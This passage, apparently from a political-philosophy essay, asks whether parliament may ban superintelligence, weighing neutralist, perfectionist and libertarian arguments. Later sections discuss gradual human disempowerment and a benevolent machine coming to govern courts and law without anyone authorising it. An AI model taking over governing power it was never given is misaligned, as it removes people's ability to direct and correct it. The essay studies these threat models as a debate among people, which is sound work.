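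But this does not settle whether parliament may pass the ban. Patten bases neutrality on fairness, since people should have a fair opportunity to live by the views they actually hold, and he treats it as a weighty reason that other reasons can defeat. The state may depart from neutrality to achieve something important, particularly if it has no other way to do so. The preambles therefore matter again as considerations to weigh, even the excellence preamble, because Patten does not exclude perfectionist considerations. Its supporters would have to show that the loss was grave and that milder measures could not prevent it. One such measure might be to fund alternatives as well. A council that builds a skateboard park can treat people evenly by also providing swimming pools and squash courts, and a government that paid for a superintelligence could also pay for laboratories that did without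 one.

| Preamble | Justification | Effect | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Passes | Fails | Unequal, but justified if the danger is real |
| Power | Passes | Fails | Unequal, but justified if rules on ownership would not work |
| Authority | Passes if self-rule is a matter of right | Fails | Unequal, but justified if forbidding government by machines would not be enough |
| Excellence | Fails | Fails | Unequal, and justified only if the loss is grave and subsidies could not prevent it |
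| Religion | Fails | Fails | Unequal, with nothing in its favour that non-believers could weigh |

Tahzib objects that Patten's test misses official favouritism that deprives nobody of an opportunity, such as a crucifix in an Italian courtroom. Patten has replied that people are also owed fair access to the state's symbols, but Tahzib thinks this makes the test so sensitive that hardly any policy could pass. The problem matters for the statute because an atheist engineer loses the same freedom under the religion preamble as under the safety preamble, but under the religion preamble she can also complain that her parliament has enacted somebody else's theology.

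Tahzib concludes that neutrality comes in degrees and depends on reasons, intentions and effects together, though he leaves open how much each should count. This account of neutrality seems right, but it doesn't help defend the excellence preamble as neutral, because Parliament would be favouring one way of life in its reason, intention and effect.

### Rawls on legitimacy

Whether parliament should care about any of this depends on why a state should be neutral. Rawls's answer in *Political Liberalism* (1993) begins with the fact that citizens of a democracy use laws to coerce one another. Those citizens will disagree about religion and the good life even if they all reason carefully and in good faith, because the evidence is complicated and their experiences differ. Rawls thinks it would be wrong for some of them to impose a view that others can reasonably reject. He concludes that political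 power is legitimate only if officials use it in accordance with a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal, could reasonably be expected to endorse.

This leads to the requirement of public reason. When fundamental matters are at stake, officials should rely on common sense, uncontroversial science and political values that citizens share, such as freedom, equality and fairness. They should not rely on scripture or on a philosopher's account of the best life.

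A woman might think the best life consists of prayer and family, and happily leave invention to a machine. She may dispute the evidence for the safety preamble, but she agrees that a serious risk of death is a reason for a law. To accept the excellence preamble, she would have to change her mind about how to live. Rawls's argument requires only that she be reasonable, whether or not she is right about prayer.

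Perfectionists reply that a state can respect her without deferring to her opinions. As Wall notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people can revise their views, and a government that openly argues for a sound ideal treats them as able to follow an argument. Martha Nussbaum answers that convictions about the meaning of life are so much a part of people that a state treats them as less than equal when it denigrates those convictions. Nussbaum's point fits the woman who prays, but it applies less clearly to somebody who merely looks forward to never working again, because that wish may not be central to who he is. A patient who wants the machine's cures can have a powerful objection to the ban without any conviction about the meaning of life.

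### Would a ban touch constitutional essentials?

Rawls applied the strict requirement only to constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice. The essentials include the structure of government and basic rights, such as the right to vote, freedom of thought and the free choice of occupation. He thought public reasons were usually preferable on other questions too, but he left legislators more freedom over matters such as national parks and arts funding.

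A ban on building superintelligence would close a line of work to AI engineers, much as ordinary industrial regulation such as a law against making nerve gas closes one to chemists. It would also restrict freedom of thought if the police had to control what mathematicians published. The strongest reason to treat the ban as a constitutional matter is that a superintelligence might govern, and whether a machine should make a country's laws is a fundamental constitutional question.

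This creates a problem for supporters of the excellence preamble, because the preamble is easiest to admit where the case for a ban is weakest. If the machine would only do research, the ban is probably ordinary legislation, and Rawls leaves some room for parliament to cite excellence. But then nobody loses collective self-rule, so the loss of human discovery alone has to outweigh the cures. If the machine would govern, the case for a ban is much stronger, but parliament has to give a public reason, and the authority preamble already offers one.

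Some neutralists are stricter than Rawls. Mang reports that Gerald Gaus applied neutrality to every political decision and required that each rational and reflective citizen have a conclusive reason to accept a law. In Gaus's example, people can agree that health is valuable but disagree about whether it is worth more than the pleasure of smoking. Even the safety preamble could fail this standard, because a dying patient might think a small risk to humanity worth taking for a cure. The standard is surely too strict if one patient's willingness to take that risk can block a law meant to prevent everyone's death.

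In his later work Gaus let different citizens accept the same law for different reasons. Parliament could then include all five preambles, and each citizen could accept the law for the reason given in any one of them. But every citizen would still need a reason, and none of the five would give one to an engineer who believes in no god, fears no owner and would gladly let a wise machine rule him.

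### Dworkin and Quong on improving other people's lives

Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin, who defined paternalism) based an argument for neutrality on the endorsement constraint, the condition that nothing improves a person's life unless that person affirms its value. He thought of living as a response to a challenge that people must interpret for themselves. On this view, a man who prays only because the law makes him gains nothing from his prayers.

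Suppose an accountant would have retired on the day the superintelligence arrived, but the ban keeps him working. His work is difficult and he does it competently, so it counts as achievement on Bradford's account. But if he considers it a waste of time, it doesn't make his life better under Dworkin's condition.

Someone who has to work because of a ban might come to value the work later. Dworkin accepted that brief coercion can benefit someone who later endorses the result, as when parents make a child practise the piano. But the endorsement does not count if the coercion produced it by making the person less able to judge. A permanent ban would raise that suspicion, since later generations would praise hard work without having seen the alternative. The same problem could arise without a ban, because people who grew up with a superintelligence might praise leisure without having done anything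 difficult.

Under Dworkin's condition, the ban would also benefit the many people who value difficult and useful work, because it would protect something they endorse. His argument shows that a ban cannot improve everyone's life in this way, so the dispute becomes one about fairness between the accountant and the people who want to go on being needed. Dworkin would have handled that by giving each of them a fair share of resources, without asking whose idea of how to live was better.

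Jonathan Quong's objection in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011) also applies to policies gentler than a ban. Quong considers a policy paternalistic if it aims to improve people's lives because of a negative judgment about their ability to run those lives well. Suppose citizens have a fair share of money and choose not to spend it on opera. A state that subsidises opera to improve their lives apparently thinks they have chosen badly. Raz mainly feared coercion, but Quong finds this judgment insulting even if nobody is coerced. A perfectionist therefore could not avoid the objection by replacing the ban with grants for human-run laboratories.

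Whether the ban insults people depends on why parliament thinks they need help. If members expect people to be too lazy to switch the machine off, Quong's description of those members is accurate. But the best perfectionist argument was that nobody can keep useful discovery going alone, however determined they are. Similarly, a government can set fishing quotas without implying that fishermen are fools, because each of them would overfish if the others did.

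Fishing quotas need no theory of the good life because the fishermen all want there to be fish. A ban on superintelligence needs no such theory either if parliament's reason is that people want to remain useful. But if people's wants are the reason, parliament must also count the people who would rather have the cures. To give the wish to be useful extra weight, members would have to make the perfectionist's claim that it is a better thing to want, which would again overrule other people's judgment about their own lives.

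### The asymmetry objection

Perfectionists have a more general reply, the asymmetry objection, which is that neutralists treat disagreement about the good life as disqualifying but disagreement about justice as normal. Tahzib divides the objection into two parts. The first is that hardly anyone denies that friendship and knowledge make a life better, or that an addict who is always chasing the next fix lives badly. The second is that reasonable people disagree about capital punishment, immigration, just wars and the distribution of wealth.

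Members who favour the power preamble will disagree about how much power is too much, because a libertarian may see lawful property where a socialist sees oppression. They will also disagree about what it takes to authorise a ruler, and whether one referendum would be enough. But nearly all of them might agree that an idle and pointless life is bad. If controversy is the problem, the excellence preamble could be the least controversial of the three.

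Quong answers that the two kinds of disagreement differ in depth. Reasonable people who argue about justice all accept freedom, equality and fairness but disagree about what these require, which Quong calls justificatory disagreement. People who argue about the good life may share no standard, which he calls foundational disagreement. After a justificatory disagreement, the losers can at least recognise the winners' reason as a reason. The libertarian who loses the vote on the power preamble also cares about freedom, but the woman who values prayer may not recognise the excellence cited in a preamble as a reason.

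This answer is more convincing for religion than for superintelligence. Danaher and his perfectionist critics agree that people need difficult things to do but disagree about whether games would be enough. They share a standard and dispute how to apply it, just as Quong says people do about justice. Quong can reply that he needs only some disagreements about the good to be foundational, because then parliament cannot count on common ground with everyone. But some disagreements about justice are equally deep. Quong excludes these by definition, since his theory does not count anyone who rejects freedom, fairness or equality as reasonable.

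### Tahzib's case for flourishing as a public reason

Tahzib asks why the definition of a reasonable person should stop at those three values. Rawls and Quong derive them from an idea of society as a fair system of cooperation between free and equal people. Tahzib proposes that society is also a shared striving for human flourishing. A reasonable person would then have to accept moral, intellectual and artistic excellence as values too, and a government that appealed to these values would be giving a public reason.

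Tahzib argues that this idea of society fits people's considered convictions better than Rawls's does. Most people see nothing wrong with public money for the arts, and after the fire at Notre Dame many thought the state had a duty to protect such buildings. Tahzib does not require anyone to live for excellence. People can accept that it is good without pursuing it, just as they can agree that health is good and never go to the gym. He considers people unreasonable only if they deny that excellence is a reason in politics at all.

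If Tahzib is right, parliament may at least consider the excellence preamble. The woman who prays could accept that discovery is valuable while caring more about other things. A strict hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure matters, would still object, but his objection would no longer rule the preamble out. This is a major drawback, because hedonism is an old and serious philosophical position, and neutralists will say that Tahzib has excluded his opponents by definition. He can answer that Quong does the same to people who reject equality.

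But even an admissible reason can be too weak to justify the law. Tahzib's example of a policy that would pass is a subsidy for art galleries, and he leaves the weight of excellence against equality or other values to more specific theories. The members who vote against the ban can accept that discovery is excellent and still think it less important than curing a child's leukaemia.

Tahzib's reason for wanting public justification makes the question of a ban closer than it might seem. He thinks it lets citizens relate to one another as civic friends, who act together on values they share. He accepts that great perfectionist gains can sometimes outweigh it, but usually little is at stake. If the state refuses to fund fumage, the art of painting with smoke, a country with a rich artistic life loses almost nothing. A superintelligence might end most useful human discovery, which would be a far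 greater loss. But citizens who refuse one another a cure because of a disputed ideal strain their friendship much more than citizens who quarrel about a grant.

Mang's more modest perfectionism, which relies on judgments that nearly everyone accepts, allows for exceptions. A hermit may gain nothing from human relationships and still have to pay taxes to promote them, but the state also funds libraries and art galleries, from which he may benefit more than others do. This kind of compensation could not justify a ban on superintelligence, because access to libraries and galleries would not make up for dying early.

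Perfectionists also have a reason to hesitate over a ban. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wall describes a restricted principle of neutrality that they can accept. If people in a society hold several ideals that no one can rank by reason, the state should support those ideals evenly. Life after a benevolent superintelligence could still contain love, worship and the enjoyment of nature, and many perfectionists doubt that anyone can rank a life devoted to these below a life of invention. A ban for the sake of the inventors would favour one kind of good life over another. Its defenders would have to show that people would actually lead worse lives with superintelligence, not just different ones.

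### Must regulators know what a good life is?

The same issue has come up in a newspaper dispute about social media. *To beat the algorithm, you need to start paying attention*, Ezra Klein's New York Times column from December 2025, discusses a case in which the US government had just failed to prove that Meta ran an illegal monopoly. Meta argued that it competes with TikTok and YouTube. People spend only 17 per cent of their time on Facebook, and 7 per cent of their time on Instagram, looking at content from friends. Klein thinks this competition has made the apps better at holding attention and worse for human flourishing, so more competition would not help.

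Klein argues that modern liberalism has trouble with adults who freely do things that may harm only themselves, and that technology companies exploit this by saying they just give people what they want. With AI companions on the way, he doubts that society can stay neutral about what it means to live well. Without some view of flourishing, he writes, people will have "no way to judge" whether technology helps or harms it. The Point's *On the Liberal Imagination* quotes him calling himself a liberal, though, and saying he wants room for different kinds of flourishing.

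Liberal Currents' *Ezra Klein, Self-Harm, and Liberal Perfectionism* replies that regulators can judge harm without taking a view of the good life. Almost all modern liberals accept seatbelt laws for adults. To prevent road deaths, a government needs some standard of what is bad, but it does not have to decide whether Thomas Aquinas or the hedonists were right about the good life. If an app does damage that also burdens other people, investigators can establish the facts and legislators can act on them. The author is not a neutralist, and points out that liberals before about 1950 all hoped to promote human flourishing in some form.

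The reply is largely right about social media. Lost sleep, anxiety and gambling debts are bad on almost anyone's view, including that of most people who suffer them. Klein's distinction between what catches people's attention and what they aspire to can also be drawn without a full theory of flourishing. A regulator could help people live by their own standards by requiring apps to let users set their own limits.

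A benevolent superintelligence is a much better example for Klein. By assumption it kills nobody, deceives nobody and leaves nobody poor. Regulators who counted only deaths, injuries and costs would find that it had done enormous good. It would also respect people's aspirations. If a woman had asked it not to write her novel for her, it would refuse to help with a difficult chapter even if she later begged. As Klein says, anyone who still thought life had become worse would need a view about what people should do with their lives.

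But it does not follow that the state may enforce that view. People need some idea of flourishing to decide how to bring up their children or whether to use the machine themselves, and they can argue about it in public without writing it into the criminal law. Klein's own proposals are milder than a criminal ban. He wants to shield children from digital temptation and make companies more liable for what goes wrong. Neither measure would stop an adult from using a safe product.

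The harm-based approach could support a ban if idleness made people miserable. Parliament could then cite the misery, which nearly everybody wants to avoid, without mentioning excellence. But a benevolent superintelligence would presumably also notice the misery, and either treat it or give people back some of their work. Only people who think a contented life can still be a wasted one would then object, and the harm-based approach could not show that they were right.

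## The libertarian objection, and whether superintelligence can be a private choice

A libertarian can oppose a ban on superintelligence without deciding whether a contented life can be wasted. Suppose a few engineers build a benevolent superintelligence with their own money, and a woman with leukaemia pays them to have it design her treatment. To enforce a ban, the police would have to stop them. A neutralist might accept this, depending on parliament's reason for the ban. A libertarian would say that no reason could justify arresting them if neither the engineers nor the patient had wronged anyone.

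The libertarian objection holds that the state may coerce people only to stop them from wronging others, and that people who build and use a benevolent superintelligence leave everyone else free to live as before. The second claim is factual, and it is much easier to dispute than the principle.

### Mill on idleness, rivals and buyers

In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill applies the harm principle to idleness and concludes that punishing it by law is tyranny unless the idle person lives on public support or has broken a contract. A ban on superintelligence would not punish idleness, but it would aim to keep people busy, and Mill also objected to indirect pressure of this kind. He regarded a tax meant to make drink harder to buy as a milder form of prohibition. Once machines did nearly all the work, most people might live on payments from the state and so fall under Mill's exception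 for public support. But that exception makes sense only if idle people live off the work of other people, and here they would be living off the work of machines.

Mill's view of competition also implies that the cancer researcher has no right to remain useful. Anyone who succeeds in a crowded profession or a competitive examination gains from other people's disappointment. Mill held that the losers have no claim to protection unless the winner used force, fraud or treachery, and a benevolent superintelligence would use none of them.

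But Mill defended competition because it serves the general interest, not because winners have a natural right to win. When one candidate beats another in an examination, a human still gets the position, and the loser can try for a different one. If a machine took almost every useful intellectual position at once, parliament would have to reconsider what served the general interest. Mill's argument allows this, though the cures would count heavily in the machine's favour.

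Mill's argument is stronger for the patient than for the company. He called trade a social act, which society may regulate, and he defended free trade more for its good results than for the liberty of sellers. But he thought a law meant to make a product impossible to obtain wronged the buyer. Alcohol dealers profit when their customers drink too much, and Mill thought this justified restricting the dealers but not prohibition, because other customers needed them for legitimate purposes. A government that followed Mill could therefore make the company warn users that their skills might fade, and perhaps stop it from encouraging dependence, but could not keep the machine from the patient.

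Supporters of a ban might find more help in Mill's discussion of slavery. He denied that people should be free to sell themselves, because the seller would be using his freedom to give up all later use of it, and he thought this reasoning applied far more widely. Permanently handing a machine control over society's direction resembles such a sale, but asking it to cure leukaemia does not, since the patient lives longer and can still run her own life. Mill's example also suggests a milder remedy than a ban. Courts refuse to enforce slave contracts, and they could likewise treat any permanent transfer of authority to a machine as void.

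### Feinberg on evils without victims

In *Some Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate* (1987), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg returned to a 1960s debate about whether the criminal law should enforce morality. He defended a view he calls liberalism, which extends Mill's harm principle to include offence. It holds that the only legitimate reason for a criminal prohibition is to prevent harm or offence to people other than the one who acts.

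Feinberg's *Harm to Self* (1986) deals with people who put only their own interests at risk. A soft paternalist lets the state interfere when a choice is not really voluntary, for example because the person is drunk or has misunderstood the facts, and lets it delay someone long enough to find out whether the choice is voluntary. A hard paternalist would override fully voluntary choices too. Feinberg accepts only soft paternalism. On his view, a government could make a man wait a month and learn what had happened to other users before he handed his career and finances over to a superintelligence, but it would have to let him go ahead if he still wanted to.

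In *Harmless Wrongdoing* (1988), Feinberg discusses evils that give nobody a grievance. The end of useful human discovery might be one. Nobody would have cheated researchers or taken anything that belonged to them, yet the world might be worse. Feinberg concedes that preventing such an evil can be a reason for a law. But he thinks it is hardly ever a strong enough reason to threaten people with prison, because those who are imprisoned do have a grievance.

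The writer Irving Kristol challenged liberals with the case of gladiators who fight to the death in a stadium, with the consent of everyone involved. Most people would want to ban the fights anyway. Feinberg replied that the fights might harm others, since a crowd that learns to enjoy killing may become dangerous. A perfectionist could say instead that some evils are bad enough to forbid even if they have no victims. That may be right about gladiators, but it's a poor argument for banning superintelligence. Gladiators die, whereas people who lived with a benevolent superintelligence would be healthy and comfortable, and the worst anyone could say about them is that too little of what they did mattered.

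### Nozick on having a say

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains a more uncompromising objection. Nozick thought only a minimal state is justified, one that protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. He later relaxed some of his views, but in a 2001 book quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, he still held that a society may compel people only to respect one another's rights.

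Many supporters of a ban would answer that superintelligence would change everybody's life, so everybody should have a say. Nozick denied that people have any general right to a say in what affects them. If four men propose to a woman, her decision will greatly affect all of them, but they do not get to vote on it. When the conductor Arturo Toscanini thought about retiring, the musicians whose jobs depended on him had no right to a say either. Nozick also imagined a group of people who borrow a bus for a year and arrange their lives around it. When the owner comes back, their dependence on the bus does not entitle them to keep it.

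The bus is an awkward example for the perfectionist argument from vital options, which are options people need because of the lives they have already built. The researcher spent twenty years relying on nobody else being able to find the cure, but she had no property right to that situation and nobody had promised her it would last.

Nozick's examples are convincing because in each one somebody clearly has the right to decide. The woman has the right to choose her husband, and the owner has the right to take back his bus. An engineer may have a similar right to sell a cure. It is much less clear that any engineer, company or group of willing users has the right to put a machine in charge of the courts.

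### Many communities instead of one

Nozick ended his book with a description of utopia. He thought people differ too much for one kind of community to be best for everyone, so he proposed a framework in which anyone may start a community and anyone may leave. *A Framework for Utopia* (Fraser Institute, 2023), a short guide to that part of the book, gives the example of the Amish, who choose to live without electricity. Outsiders have no grounds for stopping them as long as they hold nobody captive.

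A community inside the framework can be far stricter than the state around it. The residents of a town could own their land jointly, forbid superintelligence within the town and require everyone who stayed to share the hard work. A libertarian would not object as long as people could leave.

Nozick distinguished three kinds of utopians. Existential utopians want their kind of community to exist for whoever chooses it, missionary utopians hope to persuade everyone to join, and imperialistic utopians would force everyone to join. A supporter of a worldwide ban is an imperialistic utopian by this definition, though an unusual one, because she would impose a way of life that people already have.

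Some people share the perfectionist's fears but accept Nozick's limits on what the state may do about them. In his talk *Tool or Tyrant*, Brendan McCord, chair of the Cosmos Institute, warns that AI could reduce people to passive dependence, and he wants liberals to recover Aristotle's concern with flourishing. But he does not think governments can produce excellence by legislation. He hopes it will come from traditions and institutions that free people develop themselves.

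### Opponents of a ban since 2025

Few opponents of a superintelligence ban have relied on rights alone. Castro (2025) argues in *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* that a prohibition would break with an American tradition of protecting the freedom to think and innovate. He also says it would slow science and weaken the country's economy and security. He would instead address risks through oversight such as audits. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that advanced AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it, for example by helping design a universal vaccine. The policy analyst Dean Ball prefers private governance to early regulation, but he told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he found it "very troubling" that nobody had described an attractive and stable society after superintelligence.

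Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) makes a different, transhumanist case. It responds to the Future of Life Institute's statement with the familiar warning that only outlaws would build superintelligence if governments banned it. But it also says that the writer and others believe creating "superintelligent mind children" is humanity's cosmic destiny and duty, and that this belief obliges them to oppose any ban.

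For these transhumanists, a ban would forbid something close to a religious duty, which is a more serious complaint than losing a convenience. But their belief is also a conception of the good, so a neutral state could not cite humanity's destiny as a reason to permit superintelligence, just as it could not cite God's sole right to make minds as a reason to ban it. The transhumanists have a better case if they ask for the same freedom as everyone else, which is the libertarian argument again.

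Some American states have started to write a freedom of this kind into law, beginning with Montana in April 2025. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires any state or local restriction on owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. The legislators based this requirement on existing rights to property and free expression. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank that testified for a similar bill in Ohio, likewise calls computational freedom an extension of rights that people already have.

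The idea has spread unevenly. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reported bills in New Hampshire, Ohio and South Dakota, and a failed one in Idaho. According to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, Arizona passed a narrower law that stops local governments from restricting computing at home. The New Hampshire House passed *relative to the right to compute* (2026) in March 2026, but the Senate sent it for further study in May.

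These laws would do little to stop a national ban. Montana's act binds only state and local government. A later state legislature could repeal it, or make it a crime to build superintelligence and then argue that building it was no longer a lawful purpose. A court might reject that argument, because accepting it would let legislators avoid the act whenever they liked.

If the court did apply the act's test to a state ban, the preamble would matter. The act defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that the state cannot achieve by less restrictive means. Its open-ended list of examples includes fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisances from data centres. Preventing a risk of mass death would surely qualify, but a judge would be very unlikely to agree that the public needed protection from an easy life. Supporters do not present these laws as an end to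 safety rules, and the State Policy Network's *Right to Compute Explained* stresses that they leave room for focused requirements on AI in critical infrastructure.

### Using it, living among its users, and living under it

All these arguments assume that people can choose whether to use superintelligence, but that depends on how far it has spread. If it is a product on sale, an architect who wants nothing to do with it can simply not buy it, and her choice is as private as a decision not to own a television.

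If her competitors use superintelligence, she can still legally work without it, but she may not be able to make a living that way. Suppose she needs six weeks and 30,000 dollars to design a house, and a rival with a superintelligence delivers a better design the same afternoon for 300 dollars. Most of her clients will leave. Builders may also stop accepting drawings that their machines cannot check, and the planning office may close the counter where she used to hand in forms.

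If the machine also writes the building code, sets taxes and decides appeals, she cannot refuse it, because she lives under its rules whether or not she talks to it.

Competition could turn a product on sale into a machine that governs, without anyone deciding that it should. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society through many small, sensible steps, without any AI seizing power. Economies and states have served human interests partly because they could not run without people. Firms needed workers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, so both had to keep people reasonably satisfied. Once AI can do the work, that pressure weakens, and so do deliberate controls such as voting and consumer choice.

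Competition makes it hard to stop. A firm that keeps people in charge loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that holds back falls behind its neighbours. The more people conduct their affairs through AI, the harder it gets to deal with them without it, as happened with the telephone. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that people could become richer while their share of influence shrank. The architect might live very well on a public income and have no say in anything outside her house. The changes also reinforce one another, because whoever gains economic power can use it to shape politics and culture.

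*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress alongside human disempowerment. That is a fair worry about a forecast, but it matters less for the question of banning superintelligence, which arises only if progress goes that far.

It is harder to say whether the mechanism would still work if the superintelligence were benevolent. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told Robert Wiblin that it would not be enough for each person's AI to be perfectly aligned with that person, because ordinary competition would still drive a race to the bottom. The architect's AI would correctly advise her to let it do the designing. A single superintelligence acting for everyone's good could end the race, for example by refusing to undercut her. But she would then escape market pressure only because the superintelligence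 was deciding how much competition there should be in architecture, and presumably in everything else.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, finds all the known remedies horrible and thinks the problem is worst for people who reject any collective steering on principle. Most libertarians reject a good deal of it. They can reply that much of what Kulveit and colleagues describe wrongs nobody. The architect, for example, had no right to keep her clients, and Mill's point about disappointed rivals applies to her as well as to the researcher.

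Nozick imagined a world in which almost everyone wants to live in communist communities, so no other kind can survive. A holdout who dislikes sharing has no choice but to conform. Nozick insisted that the others still do not force him to, and that he has no right to their help in making his nonconformity feasible. If Nozick is right, the same applies to an architect surrounded by people who use superintelligence.

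This seems right about clients and jobs, but it doesn't extend to government. Someone who ignores a building code can eventually lose her house. Libertarians think the use of force needs a special justification, and they wouldn't accept a human ruler's power just because most people found him helpful. So they have their own reason to resist a superintelligence that governs. But the machine might hardly need to govern. If it owned nothing and commanded nobody, but every official followed its advice because the advice was good, no one would have violated anyone's rights in Nozick's sense, and the architect would still live in a world steered by the machine.

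### Three groups and three policies

Suppose 45 per cent of a country's people are relief-seekers, who want machines to take over their toil and cure their diseases. Another 35 per cent are strivers, who want difficult and useful work for themselves but do not mind how other people live. The remaining 20 per cent are steerers, who want humanity to keep directing the world's affairs. The shares are invented, and many real people would belong to more than one group.

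Parliament can ban superintelligence, permit it, or permit it while protecting communities that choose to do without it. It can protect them by giving them land, their own schools and the right to keep out machine-made work.

| Group | Ban | Permission | Permission with protected communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief-seekers (45%) | Lose the cures and the leisure | Get what they want | Get what they want |
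| Strivers (35%) | Get what they want | Keep games and family life but lose useful discovery | Get what they want, if the communities work |
| Steerers (20%) | Get what they want | Lose | Lose |
| Share that gets what it wants | 55% | 45% | 80% |

Protected communities do best in this example, and that result does not depend much on the exact figures. The strivers get what they want under both a ban and protected communities, so the comparison between the two depends only on whether relief-seekers outnumber steerers.

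That result assumes the communities work, which is doubtful. If the town accepts medicine from outside, nobody there needs the researcher's cure. If it refuses, her work matters again, but only because her neighbours will die of a disease that a clinic twenty miles away could cure. Adults may choose that for themselves, but their children have not, and few governments would let parents withhold a reliable cure for leukaemia from a six-year-old.

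Suppose protected communities give strivers only half of what they want. If half-satisfied people count as half, the total falls from 80 to 62.5 per cent, still more than the 55 per cent under a ban. A ban becomes the better policy only if the communities give strivers less than about 29 per cent of what they want. A town that used outside medicine but kept its own schools, buildings, music and local government would probably give them more than that.

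The communities would also need money and a reliable guardian. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* discusses the philosopher Chandran Kukathas, who doubts that a minimal state could look after Nozick's framework. Such a state would have to collect taxes, which could ruin communities that produce little surplus. A town without superintelligence would produce almost nothing compared with the economy around it, so the state would have to exempt it from tax or subsidise it. Nozick's libertarian state could not force other people to pay the subsidy, though a benevolent superintelligence might persuade them to.

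This policy does not help the steerers. A striver who moves to the protected town gets a life of effort, whatever happens elsewhere, but a steerer who moves there still lives in a world whose affairs human beings no longer direct. Nozick admitted that real communities, unlike those in his model, impinge on one another. The town's water, climate and security would all depend on the machine's decisions outside it.

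Relief-seekers are in the same position under an effective worldwide ban. Someone who wants the cure cannot move to a community that has it, because none does. Each policy therefore leaves some people without a suitable community to move to, so none of the three is neutral in effect. These unequal effects would not trouble Nozick, who thought that a rule could benefit some people more than others without being unfair if it had an independent justification. A law against theft, for example, is harder on people who want to steal, but it has such a justification.

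### Does a wish about other people's lives count?

Libertarians would object to counting the steerers. The relief-seekers and the strivers want something for themselves, but the steerers want everybody else to live in a certain kind of world. Nozick held that a person who is miserable because nonconformists exist somewhere in the country has suffered no harm from them and no violation of her rights. If parliament ignored the steerers' wish for that reason, the case for a ban would fail, because a ban would satisfy 35 per cent of the population, while permission with protected communities would still satisfy 45 per cent even without counting the strivers.

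The objection succeeds against some of what the steerers want. A steerer who dislikes strangers asking a machine whom to marry has no more claim against them than against people who consult astrologers. The same goes for someone who wants humans to remain the smartest beings on Earth because he enjoys being one of them. He would lose status to a better competitor, as Lee Sedol did, and no one has a right to keep that kind of status.

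But a steerer may also want the laws that bind her to come from people she can argue with and vote out. This wish is about her own life, and it involves other people only because a country can have just one set of laws. The relief-seekers' wish for a machine-run government would involve her in the same way, so libertarians cannot dismiss hers as meddling. They can reply that her wish gives her a claim against government by machine but not against a machine that designs drugs, and a ban on superintelligence would forbid both.

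The count could also change if some people's losses were greater, even if the shares stayed the same. If protected communities worked perfectly, a ban would come out ahead only if each steerer's loss under permission were more than 2.25 times each relief-seeker's loss under a ban. It is quite possible that a steerer would lose that much more than someone who merely wants a shorter working week. But the relief-seekers include people who will die without the machine's cures, and it's hard to see how a steerer could lose more than they would.

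### Which mistake could people undo?

Nobody has lived with a superintelligence, so any of these policies could turn out to be a mistake. If Parliament regrets a ban, it can repeal it, and engineers can resume their work, perhaps with better tools. People who regretted a release would have to give up a system their hospitals and courts depended on, long after the staff who used to run those institutions had retired. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human influence could be effectively irreversible.

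That is less certain if the superintelligence acts for people's good. It might switch itself off if people asked, and might make sure human doctors and judges were still trained in case they did. But people would still have to agree to ask, and each country would worry about giving up its superintelligence while its neighbours kept theirs.

A ban is also less reversible than it looks, because repealing it after ten years would not help a patient who died in the second. Waiting is worth those deaths only if people learn something from it. Suppose they think there is a 30 per cent chance that they would regret releasing superintelligence. A ban might spare them a permanent mistake if ten years with weaker AI could show them whether they would. But if they would still put the chance at 30 per cent after ten years, the ban would only delay the same risk while patients died.

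Nozick's argument for his framework gives libertarians a reason to care whether releasing superintelligence can be reversed. He thought that nobody could design the best society in advance, so people have to try out different communities and leave the ones that fail. He counted it as an advantage that they could return to an arrangement they had abandoned. An irreversible release would remove that advantage. The essayist at No Set Gauge, who wants technology to protect people's separate spheres of freedom, concedes that free competition may let some actors grow strong enough to violate everyone else's boundaries. A libertarian who accepts this could support a pause.

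The same reasoning counts against a permanent ban, since no community could find out what life with a benevolent superintelligence was like. People could still change their minds if the ban lapsed unless each new parliament renewed it. A treaty that no later parliament could reverse would take that choice away from people who had never had a vote on it.

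## Self-rule as a reason that needs no view of the good life

Steerers, the people who want humanity to keep directing the world's affairs, might object to government by a machine even if it gave everyone difficult and useful work, because nobody had given the machine the right to decide. If that objection is sound, parliament could ban superintelligence without judging how anyone should live. People who pray, invent things or do nothing all day would have the same reason to accept the ban.

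Political philosophers offer several ways to defend the complaint about losing self-rule. Philip Pettit would appeal to freedom from masters, and John Rawls to capacities that every citizen needs. Others argue that a ruler needs authorisation as well as good results to be legitimate. All of them had human rulers in mind, who are seldom both wise and kind, but a benevolent superintelligence would be both.

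### Pettit on kind masters

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit argues that a slave is not free even if his owner never beats him and lets him work, marry and travel as he likes, because he does everything with the owner's permission. If freedom meant only that nobody interferes, the slave would be free for as long as the owner stayed in a good mood. Pettit calls the slave's condition domination, which means being subject to another's power to interfere that one does not control, even if the other never uses it. A later example of his is Nora in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald dotes on her and lets her do nearly anything she likes, though nineteenth-century law would let him forbid nearly all of it.

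A benevolent superintelligence that ran the courts, the police and the power stations would have the kind of power over everyone that Torvald has over his wife Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. Pettit thinks people have reason to want freedom from such power whatever else they want, whether they are monks or gamblers, so a neutral state could promote it. Someone with a master has to watch the master's moods, flatter him and keep a plan ready in case he changes his mind. By Pettit's test, free people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference.

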